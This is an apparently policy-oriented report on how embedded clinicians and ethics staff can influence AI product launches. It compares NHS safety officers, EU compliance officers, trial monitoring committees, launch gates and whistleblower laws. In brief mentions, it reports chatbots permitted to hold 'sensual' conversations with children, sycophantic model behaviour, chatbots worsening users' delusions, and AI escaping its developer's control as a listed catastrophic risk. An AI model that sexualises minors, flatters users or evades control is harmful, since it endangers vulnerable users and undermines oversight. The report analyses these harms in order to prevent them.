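None of these studies compares clinicians with other ethics staff. Launch dates, growth targets and reorganizations affect everyone in a company, so embedded clinicians probably also depend on invitations and allies. One study in Deng and colleagues' review found that healthcare experts who worked with AI developers also worried that the pressure to reach the market quickly and make a profit conflicted with medical ethics.

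A professional code makes a clinician's objections less personal. Participants in Google's workshops sometimes asked the facilitators, "Are you imposing your values on us?" A psychologist can answer that the duty to avoid harm belongs to the profession and existed before the product did, though the code may not contain a rule that settles the matter, as the log-off example showed. Clinicians can also describe harm in terms that managers and lawyers recognize, such as a suicide attempt or a manic episode. Since the lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta, such harms have carried an obvious legal risk. The legal risk of slower harms, such as lost sleep or a shrinking circle of friends, is still hard to estimate, and a clinician who relies on legal arguments may find that managers listen only about emergencies.

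Clinicians may lose credibility when they get technical details wrong. In one Google workshop, a facilitator made a mistake about how the team's system worked, and several engineers visibly lost interest. They joined in again after a colleague who knew the technology admitted the error and explained why the ethical point still held. A psychiatrist who misdescribes how a chatbot learns could lose engineers' attention in the same way, so presenting alongside an engineer would help.

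The greatest difference between clinicians and AI ethicists is probably that clinicians can go back to treating patients. An AI ethicist with a reputation for blocking launches may have only a few other employers to turn to, most with similar products and deadlines. A psychiatrist can therefore be more stubborn. This advantage shrinks with time, because skills fade and licensing boards may ask for proof of recent training or practice. It also shrinks if the company pays well or pays partly in shares that employees forfeit by leaving. Having a licence also adds a risk, because a complaint to the board could follow a clinician into the next job.

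### The approval of Meta's chatbot rules

Ethics staff can also lend their authority to a decision without anyone knowing what they thought of it. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carried a Reuters report of 14 August 2025 on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. It allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

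Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages had been "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. According to the document, its standards described acceptable answers, not necessarily ideal ones.

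Meta's explanation leaves much unexplained. The document distinguished acceptable from unacceptable ways for a chatbot to talk to a child, and set a specific limit for children under 13. Someone therefore seems to have thought about where to draw the line, which makes a simple mistake less likely. But some of the people who approved the document may not have thought about it.

The chief ethicist's position is unknown. The ethicist may have agreed with the passages, or objected to them, lost the argument and approved the rest. The ethicist may also have never read them in a document of that length, or someone may have added them after the approval. Each possibility would point to a different failure, and a list of people who approved the rules isn't enough to tell which one occurred. US senator Edward Markey (2025) asked Meta in a letter that September how it had approved the document and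 how examples got into it. A dated record of who added each example, and of any objections, would resolve most of the questions about the ethicist's part.

The approval may have done harm even if the ethicist had doubts, because a contractor who was uneasy about a rule could have seen that the company's lawyers and its chief ethicist had accepted it, and assumed they knew better.

### OpenAI's head of ethics

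OpenAI's head of ethics, reportedly the only person at the company whose job was wholly devoted to ethics, left in July 2026. No reason is public, and OpenAI has not appointed a replacement. The company says its ethics work is spread across teams.

Spreading the work has advantages, because one person could have examined only a small share of OpenAI's products, and colleagues on product teams hear about plans earlier. The psychiatrist who moved from OpenAI's expert council to its policy staff covers a narrower field than a general ethicist would, but she may have more influence within it.

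When ethics is everyone's responsibility, there is a risk that no one in particular does the work. Some product teams told Ali and colleagues' interviewees that ethics was "somebody else's problem", and studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues often found it unclear who was responsible for keeping ethics records. Employees on a product team also have a launch to deliver, whereas a separate ethicist might not. To judge OpenAI's arrangement, an outsider would need to know who can now object to a launch on ethical grounds and who has to respond to the objection.

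### Dismissals and disputed reasons

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the head of its product policy team, who had opposed the company's plan for adult mode. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

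The public evidence does not show which account is right. She lost her job after objecting, but that does not prove she lost it because she objected, and a company must be able to act on a complaint of discrimination even when the person accused is also a critic. Her former colleagues may not know either. Some may have become more careful about objecting, which could happen even if the reason OpenAI gave was the real one.

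Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of the risk that people from marginalized groups take in ethics work. In November 2020 Google asked Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet them. In December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she said that it had fired her.

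### Staying or leaving

Ethics staff who stay at a company can see its plans, speak to decision-makers and perhaps be present when a crisis makes managers willing to listen. They do not have to approve of the company or keep quiet. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the example of Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its methods for controlling AI would fail. He put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than people. He still works there. Probably few employees of other companies could say something similar in public and keep their jobs.

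Leaving can draw attention to a problem, as it did when Axon's board members resigned over the Taser drone, and it ends the employee's part in the harm. It is also not always reasonable to expect an employee to stay. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected to be the one who would discover a serious problem after launch and have to expose it. He had realized that "there were really no protections in place for me".

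The effects of leaving are harder to predict when the person goes to a competitor. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts how senior researchers who disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety left and founded Anthropic in 2020 and 2021. Jan Leike, who said that safety at OpenAI had not kept pace with its products, later joined Anthropic too. The departures created another company with a serious safety research programme, but they also intensified competition and left OpenAI with fewer people who might object.

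People often justify staying by saying that somebody else would do the job anyway. This is often true for an engineer asked to build a harmful feature, but it is a poor excuse. It can be a better argument for someone whose job is to object, because the replacement might object less, or the company might not appoint one, but only as long as the objections have some effect. An ethicist or clinician who cannot point to anything their objections changed in the past year, and whose name the company uses to reassure the public, is probably helping the company more than its users. Clinicians can leave more easily than most, since they have other work to go to.

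### Who remains

Ethics staff have to persuade colleagues who may have given ethics little weight when choosing a job. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Of six considerations, pay came first on average and ethical concerns came last. Among those who had concerns about a practice and had applied to a company linked to it, only 55% said that learning about the link made them less likely to apply. The respondents were a small group of volunteers in a weak job market, and several said they would take almost any job.

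Leading AI companies may also attract people who already believe in their goals. Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said "deep believers" often left universities for these companies. Such people may take the dangers of AI seriously and still think their employer should be the one to build it.

Departures can make an ethics team less likely to oppose a harmful launch, even if nobody changes their mind and the company never punishes anyone for objecting. Suppose that 20 of a company's 40 ethics staff would formally oppose such a launch and 20 would not. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second leave each year, and the company replaces none of them, about seven objectors and 15 others remain after three years. The share who would object falls from half to about a third. These numbers are invented, and no study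 has measured the real rates.

Those who remain may also underestimate how many colleagues agree with them. Among the final-year students and recent graduates in Abdalla and colleagues' survey, 23% were strongly concerned about working for a company known to damage people's mental health. They guessed that only 6% of people in their field felt the same. Employees who make the same mistake may each stay silent about a shared concern at a launch meeting.

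## Which organisational arrangements protect professional judgement?

Clinical trials probably protect professional judgement best, because independent committees see the data on harm while a trial is running and can recommend stopping it. Health software in England needs a clinician's sign-off, and EU law protects several kinds of compliance officer from retaliation, but there is little evidence that either arrangement often stops a product. Few of these rules give clinicians a say over consumer chatbots or social media, where they mostly depend on the arrangements their company has chosen to set up.

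### The NHS clinical safety officer

Two national standards govern the safety of software used in health and adult social care in England. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the hospital, surgery or care provider that uses the software. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk. Two clinicians should therefore examine every product, including one who does not work for the company selling it.

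The officer oversees a search for ways the product could hurt a patient. Suppose a company makes an app that reminds people to inject insulin. Staff notice that a reminder could arrive twice when a phone changes time zone, and that a patient who took two doses could pass out. They record this in the hazard log, along with the fix (the app blocks a second reminder for several hours) and the risk that remains. The log supports the clinical safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe to release. The officer can withhold sign-off if they find the argument weak.

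Some suppliers also need NHS England's approval before launch. Under the requirements in NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, its safety group issues a "Clinical Authority to Release" once a product has passed the necessary assessments.

Registration means that officers take a personal risk when they sign. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), a blog post by a clinical safety consultancy, counts this as an advantage of the arrangement. Registration also gives officers a professional duty that their employer can't waive.

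In practice, there is often no record of the check. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of these, 178 reported a total of 14,747 products in use, with each product counted once for every organisation that used it. Among the products with adequate records, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had neither. Only 13 organisations reported full compliance. One of them had 50 products, so the number of products alone does not explain the failures elsewhere.

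A missing document does not prove that nobody considered safety. Many of the products were old, and a council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems that have run for years without trouble are probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for a long time. Errors in one version of QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, went unnoticed for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people.

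The officers have very little time. *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a BMJ Group press release of August 2026 about a follow-up study, reports an average of 1.3 full-time officers per NHS trust. With an average of 107 products per trust, each full-time officer would have about 82 products and fewer than three working days a year for each. Free-text answers suggested that officers had even less time than this, because most also had other jobs. At 11 organisations, a senior leader such as the chief nurse held the role.

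Training typically takes nine to 12 hours. Some safety cases are lightly edited templates, and others come from another organisation whose wards and staff may be quite different. Mawson (2026), in *How tick-box compliance risks patients' lives*, finds the same habit among developers and the organisations that use their products. He is a clinical safety officer and runs a consultancy in the field, so he stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

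Neither study recorded how often officers refused to sign, or what happened when they did. The evidence therefore shows how often organisations skip the check, but not how well it works when they carry it out. The standards have no rule against dismissing an officer who refuses, although Oskrochi and colleagues note that officers often have to challenge senior people during a purchase or a development sprint.

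Although the standards are described as mandatory, health bodies are still legally required only to "have regard to" the current versions, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Parliament has since created a power to require compliance and, from February 2026, to extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the standards. Participants in the review's focus groups consistently considered the current means of enforcement insufficient.

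NHS England ran a public consultation on the revision from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The questionnaire included questions about whether to keep the clinical safety officer at all, whether officers need protected time, and whether people without professional registration should be allowed to do the job. Opening the role to them would make officers easier to find, but an unregistered officer has no licensing board to cite when a manager insists. Giving existing officers more time would be a better remedy.

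### Officers whom EU law protects

European law instead lets companies choose their own compliance officers but restricts how companies may treat them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, requires every manufacturer to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. The Digital Services Act requires a compliance function at platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

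| Officer | Words on independence | Words on dismissal or reprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Person responsible for regulatory compliance (Article 15) | None | "shall suffer no disadvantage within the manufacturer's organisation" |
| Data protection officer (GDPR, Article 38) | "does not receive any instructions regarding the exercise of those tasks" | "shall not be dismissed or penalised" for performing them |
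| Head of compliance (Digital Services Act, Article 41) | The function is "independent from their operational functions" | Removal only with "prior approval of the management body" |

Of the three, the medical device officer works closest to product release. This person must ensure that each device is properly checked before release, that the technical documents stay up to date and that the company reports serious incidents. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023), which is not binding, advises that confirming a document exists is not enough and that the officer may examine whether it is relevant and consistent. It also interprets "no disadvantage" as covering dismissal. However, the officer may be a lawyer or an engineer, and has no explicit power to stop a release. The rule applies only to products that the maker intends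 for a medical purpose, so it excludes most general chatbots.

The EU may soon loosen this rule. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes a December 2025 proposal to drop the specific qualifications and require only "requisite expertise". Small firms would need only access to an officer, rather than one permanently at their disposal. The memorandum gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected date of adoption. The change would save small companies money, but a consultant a start-up calls occasionally is unlikely to hear about a risky feature before launch.

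Courts have tested the data protection officer's safeguards most thoroughly. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a German company had removed an officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The court held that the GDPR forbids any decision that ends an officer's duties, puts the officer at a disadvantage or penalises them because of how they did the job. This protection covers outside contractors as well as employees. Countries may add stronger protections. German law allows dismissal only for serious cause and generally protects the officer's employment for a year after the role ends, so an employer can't retaliate as soon as the appointment finishes.

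The court also held that no protection may keep in place an officer who lacks the necessary skills or has a conflict of interest, such as another job in which they decide why and how the company uses personal data. Applying the same rule on conflicts of interest to embedded clinicians would help them too. For example, Cerebral's chief medical officer was best placed to object to the prescribing target but also had to meet it.

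The penalty for breaking the rule can be too small to deter a company that badly wants to be rid of a critic. Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* describes a Brussels case in which the employer could not prove that it had dismissed a data protection officer for reasons unconnected with the role. Placing the burden of proof on the employer helped the officer, but the court awarded only three months' salary.

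Data protection officers advise and monitor but cannot veto a product. Their strongest support comes from outside the company, because they are the contact point for a regulator that can impose large fines. When 25 European data protection authorities surveyed officers and their organisations in 2023, they found that some officers lacked resources, had conflicting roles or did not report to top management. The survey did not measure how often an officer's advice changed a product.

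The Digital Services Act is the law closest to the work of a clinician at a social media company. It requires large platforms to assess risks that include serious harm to users' mental well-being, and the head of compliance must ensure that the company identifies these risks and takes reasonable steps to reduce them. The head reports directly to the management body, so a product manager can't remove them, but the management body can. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm users. If that view is right, having a compliance function does not guarantee an adequate assessment. A clinician could still benefit from working under the head of compliance, who has a legal right to warn the management body.

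### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

In a large drug trial, a data monitoring committee sees the results while the trial is still running. The doctors treating the patients and the company paying for the trial normally don't see them until the end. The committee usually consists of doctors and a statistician with no stake in the outcome. They meet at set times, compare the groups and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the company makes the final decision.

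The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a famous example. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with irregular beats were more likely to die. The trial enrolled only people whose irregular beats had responded to a drug, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. In April 1989 the committee recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The drugs had reduced irregular heartbeats but killed some of the patients.

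The committee changed a decision that clinical opinion alone would probably have got wrong, because most doctors expected the drugs to help. The case therefore shows the value of independent data as much as that of professional judgement. Return visits to a chatbot could similarly mislead a company into believing that the chatbot helps its users.

Committees need a rule for stopping because repeated checks produce false alarms. If a committee looks at the data five times and stops whenever a difference passes the usual 5% test, it will stop about 14% of trials in which the treatment has no effect. One common rule demands much stronger evidence early on. For five equally spaced looks, the difference at look number k must exceed

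2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors

A standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. The threshold for stopping is 4.56 standard errors at the first look, 3.23 at the second, 2.63 at the third and 2.04 at the last. The difference in deaths in the heart trial was about 3.9 standard errors. The trial had its own rule, but under this one the committee could have stopped at the second look. Committees often accept weaker evidence when stopping for harm than when stopping for benefit.

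The recommendation has force because ethics boards, regulators and often a public funder also oversee trials. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring board privately told the company and the US government that the figure might be based on outdated data. A government institute made the concern public within hours, and two days later the company revised the figure to 76%. The correction was small, but few advisers to technology companies could have obtained one so quickly.

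These committees can fail too. The sponsor normally pays the members and may choose them. A trial that stops early has less data, which can exaggerate a benefit or leave a rare side effect undiscovered. The committee also sees only what the trial measures.

A product experiment would have to copy several features at once. The company would name the harm and the stopping threshold before the test started, and measure the harm in randomly chosen groups. Outsiders would see the comparison before the product team did, and send their recommendation to an executive without a growth target. A regulator or ethics board would learn if the executive rejected it. A committee that meets twice a year could not supervise two-week tests, so software would have to check the harm against the threshold every day and alert the members when it was crossed.

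Most A/B tests don't need this oversight. It would suit tests that run for months and involve changes such as a more affectionate chatbot voice, where the possible harm is serious and grows with use. A committee would not solve the problem of consent, which researchers in clinical trials obtain before they enrol anyone.

### What a company can set up by itself

A launch gate for harm reverses the usual burden of proof. In an ordinary A/B test, the company holds back a product if the data show that it is worse. With the gate, the company launches only if the data show that it is not much worse:

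d + 1.96 × SE < m

Here d is the measured increase in harm, SE is its standard error and m is the largest increase the company will accept. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If m is, for example, a tenth of that, it is 0.007 percentage points.

| Users in each group | Measured increase | Left side of the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | None | 0.018 points | Fails |
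| 2.3 million | None | 0.005 points | Passes |

An ordinary test of the smaller size would probably pass the change, whereas the gate shows that the team doesn't yet know whether the change is harmful. But even with 2.3 million users per group, the gate would fail a harmless change about one time in five by chance.

Such gates can decide whether a product launches, as Facebook's concern about lost sessions did, and a harm measure with the same status might be equally powerful. But a gate can only catch problems it measures, and OpenAI's gates in April 2025 did not measure sycophancy. Executives can also set m generously or waive the gate when a competitor is about to launch. A company that took the gate seriously would have someone outside the product team set m, and would record who approved each waiver and why.

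When clinicians report to someone outside the product team, the person whose launch they might delay does not control their pay and promotion. Reporting to the legal department has a drawback, because lawyers may care most about what is in writing, as the edits to Instagram's slides suggest. Reporting directly to the board or chief executive, as a data protection officer does, is better. This recommendation rests mainly on reasoning, since no study has compared clinicians under different managers.

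The right to publish is most useful when it is in the contract from the start. In the 1990s the Toronto blood specialist Nancy Olivieri came to believe that a drug she was testing for the company Apotex was failing some patients and might harm them. She had signed a confidentiality agreement, and when she decided to tell her patients, Apotex ended the trials and threatened to sue. She told them anyway and published her findings in 1998. An independent inquiry later supported her and criticized her hospital and university for giving her too little help. Other scientists disagreed with her about the drug, which regulators eventually approved, but the contract nearly kept that dispute out of the journals, where it belonged.

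Many research contracts now give a sponsor a month or two to comment on a paper but no power to block it. A technology company could give its clinicians the same terms. The clinicians would have to leave out users' private information and could reasonably leave out trade secrets. DeepMind Health's reviewers had a right to publish and used it, but their panel was still disbanded.

Companies could also promise to give written reasons when they reject advice. Meta already does this with its Oversight Board, a group of outsiders who judge disputes about posts. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, and Meta must respond publicly to its wider recommendations, normally within 60 days. Members serve renewable three-year terms, and Meta has put money for the board into a trust that it can't take back. The board can therefore criticize Meta without putting that money at risk.

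Even so, the board has little influence over what Meta does not bring to it. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The board later objected that Meta had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure. The board deals with posts, not with features such as notifications, but a clinical panel could have the same terms and budget. The panel would also need a rule requiring the company to submit certain products for review.

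### Whistleblower laws and professional bodies

The newest American whistleblower law, California's SB 53, leaves out most mental health harm. It has been in force since January 2026 and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks at the developers of the most advanced AI models. They may report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or an AI escaping its developer's control.

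A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over a year in 60 separate conversations would not meet that definition. A psychologist who reported it would have to rely on other laws.

| Law | Would it cover a report that a chatbot worsens delusions? |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not |
| California's general whistleblower law | Only if the employee reasonably believes the company is breaking a law |
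| New York's general whistleblower law | Probably, if the danger to public health is substantial and specific |
| British whistleblowing law | Probably, since it covers danger to any individual's health |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Probably, if the company failed to respond to a specific danger to public health |

The federal bill dates from May 2025 and has sponsors from both parties. It has apparently not passed, and it will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

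All of these laws provide a remedy only after an employer has retaliated. An employee who loses their job can sue, perhaps for years, and may win money or reinstatement. Meanwhile, the product stays on sale unless a regulator or the press takes up the report. The laws also protect the employee more than their professional judgement, because a manager can lawfully reject a psychologist's advice as long as they don't punish the psychologist for reporting the problem. Inside a company, the laws' main value may be to make threats of dismissal less credible.

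Professional bodies could help earlier. A clinician who has to decide by Friday whether to write a prompt for teenagers needs confidential advice from someone who knows both the professional code and the industry. A published opinion on common requests would be even more useful, because the clinician could forward it to a manager. An American association could also copy the General Medical Council's rule against contracts that silence doctors about patient safety, and companies that wanted to hire its members would then have to change their contracts.

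### Laws on therapy and companion chatbots

Several American states have passed laws on chatbots that offer therapy or companionship. Some encourage or require a clinician's involvement, and others require a crisis plan.

- Utah (2025) gives makers of mental health chatbots a legal defence if, among other things, they file a policy showing that licensed therapists took part in development and review.
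- Illinois (2025) forbids companies to offer therapy by AI. A licensed professional may use AI for support but must make the therapeutic decisions. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.
- Nevada (2025) bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care.
- New York (in force since November 2025) requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to crisis services.
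- California's SB 243 (in force since January 2026) requires a similar protocol and makes operators publish it. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

Washington and Oregon passed their own companion chatbot laws in 2026, which take effect in January 2027.

Utah's defence is the most interesting for embedded clinicians because it gives a company a financial reason to involve them before launch. But a company could satisfy the wording by paying a therapist to attend a few meetings. The law would protect professional judgement better if the filed policy had to include the therapists' objections and the company's replies.

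The maker of Ash, an AI therapy app, stopped offering it in Illinois because of the state's law and asked users to complain to their legislators. The company argued that the state had banned a product built for mental health while leaving general chatbots alone. The objection is reasonable, since people can still discuss their depression with ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as therapy. A strict rule for products sold as therapy may push companies to call them something else.

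Outside clinicians can use California's published protocols to compare companies and criticize weak plans. Nobody yet knows whether the laws have reduced harm. A company can also apply a good protocol badly, and an annual count of referrals does not show whether users got help.

A crisis protocol also helps clinicians who object to a feature. If a new version of a chatbot fails to recognise suicidal users, a clinician in California can argue that launching it would break the law. California's general whistleblower law would cover a clinician who reported that breach to the state, but SB 53 alone would not.

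### Delay, vetoes and routine signatures

All these arrangements take time, and delay can also hurt users. OpenAI's break reminder was already late, and a slow review could have postponed it further. A sensible system would let companies launch safeguards quickly and check them afterwards. It would also focus reviews on the riskiest changes, because a clinician who needs two days per review can complete about ten a month, while a large company may test hundreds of changes. NHS England's focus groups widely supported a tiered approach, with fewer requirements for low-risk products.

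The argument against binding advisory boards is that experts in harm lose nothing when a useful product never appears. The same argument applies to vetoes. An officer whose licence is at stake has even more reason to refuse, so a veto would probably block too many useful products. Monitoring committees reduce this problem by looking at benefits and harms together, so a clinician with power over a launch should also see the evidence of benefit.

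A recorded override is often better than a veto. A clinician can stop a launch, but a named executive can restart it by writing down the objection, the reason for rejecting it and the date. Executives keep the final decision but can't later say they didn't know about the objection. After a disaster, outsiders could find out who decided, which remains unclear in the Tumbler Ridge case and for Meta's chatbot rules. Because a plaintiff's lawyer could obtain the record, an executive would think harder before overriding the clinician, but few companies are likely to adopt the arrangement unless a law or regulator requires it.

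Sign-off can also become routine, as it reportedly did at Cigna and as the NHS's recycled safety cases suggest. Counting refusals helps a little. If an officer has approved 300 releases in a row, the true refusal rate is probably below 1%, but the releases may all have been good. For a better check, a company could occasionally give reviewers a proposal with a serious flaw and see whether they catch it. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds pictures of fake weapons to their X-ray images.

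### The arrangements compared

In this table, E marks scores based on cases, surveys or other data about what happened, and R marks scores based on the wording of a rule or on reasoning. The scores are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | Access to information | Power to stop | Protection from reprisal | Public visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS clinical safety officer | Medium (R) | Low in practice (E) | Low (R) | Low (E) |
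| EU medical device officer | High (R) | Medium (R) | Medium (R) | Low (R) |
| Data protection officer | Medium (E) | Low (R) | Medium (E) | Low (R) |
| Digital Services Act head of compliance | High (R) | Low (R) | Medium (R) | Medium (R) |
| Data monitoring committee | High (E) | High (E) | High (R) | Medium (E) |
| Launch gate for harm | High (R) | High, if waivers are rare (R) | Low (R) | Low (R) |
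| Outside board with its own budget and public replies | Medium (E) | Low on products (E) | High (R) | High (E) |
| Whistleblower laws | None added (R) | Low (R) | Medium (R) | Medium (R) |
| State chatbot laws | Low (R) | Medium (E) | None added (R) | Medium (R) |

The monitoring committee scores well partly because the trial it monitors already has randomly assigned groups, defined harms and an outside authority. Without these, a committee appointed by a technology company would be another advisory board.

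Some of the arrangements make up for each other's weaknesses. A launch gate turns a clinician's concern into a measure that a product must meet before release, but someone the product team can't fire needs to choose the measure and refuse waivers. German law on data protection officers offers a model for that person's contract. If a company wanted to start with one change, the recorded override would probably be the cheapest, since it needs no new staff and delays a launch only when a clinician has objected.
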